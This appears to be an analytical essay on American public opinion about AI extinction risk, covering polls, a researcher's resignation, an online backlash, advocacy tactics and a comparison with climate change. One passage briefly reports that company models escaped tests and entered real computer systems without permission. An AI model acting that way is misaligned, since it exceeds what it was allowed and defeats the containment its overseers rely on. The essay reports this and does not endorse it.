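The fourth claim is the most popular, at least without the "therefore". In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop for now. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

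The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, got a stronger result with a different question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the survey the institute sponsored of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it had been proved safe and controllable. People may find it easier to forgo superhuman AI, which they have never used, than "powerful AI systems", which might include the chatbot they use at work.

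Slowing AI development loses much of its appeal when it has to compete with other policies. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent chose holding companies liable for harm and 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety. Respondents most wanted government action on privacy and child safety. Congress could satisfy most of them with a strong privacy law that placed no limit on training a dangerous model.

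### Trends since 2023

General unease about AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and on some measures it has barely changed since. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was 52 per cent again in results published in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is still rising among young adults, who worry that AI will take jobs.

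Other measures have moved more. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

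None of these questions mentions extinction. YouGov's 46 per cent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in 2026 suggest a large rise in fear of extinction, but the wording differs too much to say how large.

### Whether the warnings are a distraction

Some writers think that warnings about extinction have had too much attention. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and of paradise both exaggerate what AI can do, and that this helps the companies selling it by making their products sound powerful enough to be worth investing in. They also fear that people who worry about a future catastrophe will neglect the workers and minorities whom AI is harming now.

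Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the second of these objections in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

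This is good evidence that one fear doesn't displace another, at least right after people read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time and space. A senator can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction but may get only one AI bill to a vote.

It is harder to test whether companies promote the warnings for profit. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) presents a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans now accept AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. But only 24 per cent of adults in Quinnipiac's poll had even some trust in those leaders, so it seems unlikely that most people who fear extinction do so on the executives' word alone.

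### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that AI systems would soon be able to "acquire real power and resources", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave,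 according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. His warning is therefore hard to explain as an advertisement for the company, though this doesn't show that he was right.

MPR News carried an Associated Press report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure almost certainly counts views, and one person who sees five posts in a thread can add five views. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, put the total at 173 million views by late September. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people read the posts.

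Better evidence of their effect comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. According to Johnston, its data suggested that AI became more salient to the public in one week than it had over the previous year. Salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, can rise without anyone changing their opinion. This may be what happened, because 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac at the end of September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

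Within days of Coxon's resignation and a call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development, dozens of accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 of these posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised the evaluators at METR. All nine lines of attack became much more common immediately after the two events.

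Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts connected with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that the AI industry supports. But he found other prolific critics with no known ties to the industry. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype. Johnston selected the accounts because they were making these attacks, so his analysis can show which of them were loudest, but not what share of all scepticism about AI risk comes from the industry. The simultaneous rise in posts doesn't prove coordination, since the same news was prompting everyone to post. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings.

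Trump joined in on 14 September, posting that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". These attacks rejected the idea outright rather than diluting it, and tied it to groups that many Republicans dislike. Environmentalism became partisan in a similar way, but concern about AI had not done so by the end of the month. In the AP-NORC poll, which began ten days after Trump's post, 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats still thought AI was developing too fast. Only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well.

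Trump's own position then softened. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had moved from rejecting the first two claims to accepting a weak form of the fourth, for which "guardrails" is a convenient word because it doesn't specify what an AI company may not do.

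### The creators who could post about anything

Some groups that warn about AI have tried to reach the public through people outside their own circle. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a programme of that name in Berkeley in July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with extinction from AI, partly funded it. Nearly 60 content creators lived rent-free for a month on condition that each posted at least one short video a day. The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed.

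The organisers tried hard to persuade participants that they didn't have to mention AI. Ronny Fernandez, one of the two founders, said he would encourage videos that argued against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and never saw one that did. The message that AI will kill us "reproduced itself anyway". Posters made by participants, including one that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", appeared at a protest in San Francisco that month.

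The result is less surprising given who was there. The two founders chose the participants, nearly all of whom had applied out of admiration for one of them. The participants then lived together in a building that serves as a clubhouse for people worried about AI, and met visitors including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Fernandez himself recognised that participants had an incentive to agree with the people running the programme. A better test would be what the creators post a year later, when they are living among their own friends.

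In addition, only part of the idea survived. Participants could not fit an explanation of why AI might escape control on a poster, but they did include another belief common among their hosts. One poster read "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK", referring to the hope that technology will transform human beings, which most people who are angry about AI do not share.

The public may not have seen much of the message either. The programme's most-watched video was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. Another, which got more than 6 million views, debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use. That may have made the debate more accurate, but it can't have pleased environmentalists who campaign against data centres, whom some people in AI safety want as allies.

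### Whether to seek allies

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that complicated arguments about losing control of AI won't attract a mass membership. He thinks a popular movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and that these alliances would ruin the original idea.

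He expects those causes to take over because AI safety has no stable demand to unite its members. The policies that would reduce the risk change with the technology. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand, but many members would see dropping it as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seatbelts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable number, so members would drift towards causes with simpler demands.

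Leicht also warns that paying to build a movement makes real support look fake. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Leicht prefers narrow groups with a particular constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people and has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks being ignored is a greater danger to the AI safety movement than having its ideas diluted. He told Transformer that the movement will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with other constituencies. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Its demands included a pause that would apply only if every company agreed to it. McCoy expects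 the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, agrees. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He also thinks the people already working on AI safety are stuck. If extinction ranks last among the public's concerns, as the Seismic survey found, campaigners would risk little public support for the idea by joining a coalition.

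McCoy's account of what the causes share shows why Leicht is worried. McCoy calls job loss and surveillance symptoms, and says the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaires who want to concentrate power in their companies. This is a different claim from the first of the four. If the government took over every AI company, the billionaires would lose their power, but officials might be no better at controlling a superhuman system. A movement that adopted McCoy's diagnosis could therefore achieve all its demands without removing the original danger.

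Whether an alliance helps its smaller member depends largely on whether the allies' demands compete. Suppose that 10,000 people who fear extinction join 90,000 who fear for their jobs. If Congress will pass only one AI bill and the coalition votes on which to support, the jobs bill will win. If Congress will pass a package, the larger group can also demand mandatory testing of AI models without giving up much, and the smaller group gains 90,000 supporters it could not have recruited alone.

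Events since then have given each side some support. As Leicht predicted, opponents accused AI safety groups of running a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign. But many of the attacks targeted effective altruists and METR, which belong to the expert side of the field he hoped to protect, and they followed a single resignation rather than a mass movement. The huge response to Coxon, who warned about superintelligence directly, is evidence against McCoy's view that warnings about extinction need allies to be heard. However, it was one unusual event, and attention may fade before it produces votes.

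In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans attached similar importance to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, but Democrats cared more about minimising environmental harm. An alliance with trade unions therefore seems less likely to divide the public by party than one with environmental groups, though union leaders might still bring partisan loyalties.

### How AI differs from climate change

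People usually compare AI risk to climate change, but the two differ in ways that affect what the public can be persuaded to support. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. A limit on those companies would require no immediate sacrifice from most voters, who could keep using the models they already have. Like limits on CFCs, which came mostly from a few firms, it would also be easier to enforce.

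But those few companies are very rich and have a lot to lose. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Some of the companies' founders were also early believers in the risk, which confuses the public about who is on which side. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has remarked that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

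The promised benefits of AI are also harder to replace than coal power. A household can get the same electricity from wind or the sun, but AI developers promise things that nobody has yet. In Anthropic's survey, 48 per cent of people put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. A campaigner who wants to stop the most advanced systems may have to tell a patient that a cure will come later. This probably helps explain why most people prefer slowing AI development to stopping it.

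Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so environmentalists can cite them to answer doubters. AI researchers are much less united about the risks of AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming, but it is hard to turn into a slogan. People who retell it can easily change it into the false claim that experts say AI will kill us, or the true one that experts say it probably won't.

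Climate campaigners have also had decades to correct their mistakes. The scientist James Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and governments agreed on the Paris temperature limits 27 years later. If Coxon's warning about the end of the decade is right, AI campaigners have about four years. A short deadline gives institutions less time to absorb the movement, a process that took decades in community mediation. But it also gives campaigners less time to recover if Congress passes a weak law and considers the matter settled. If the deadline is wrong, anyone who campaigned on it will have to explain in 2031 why people should still listen to them.
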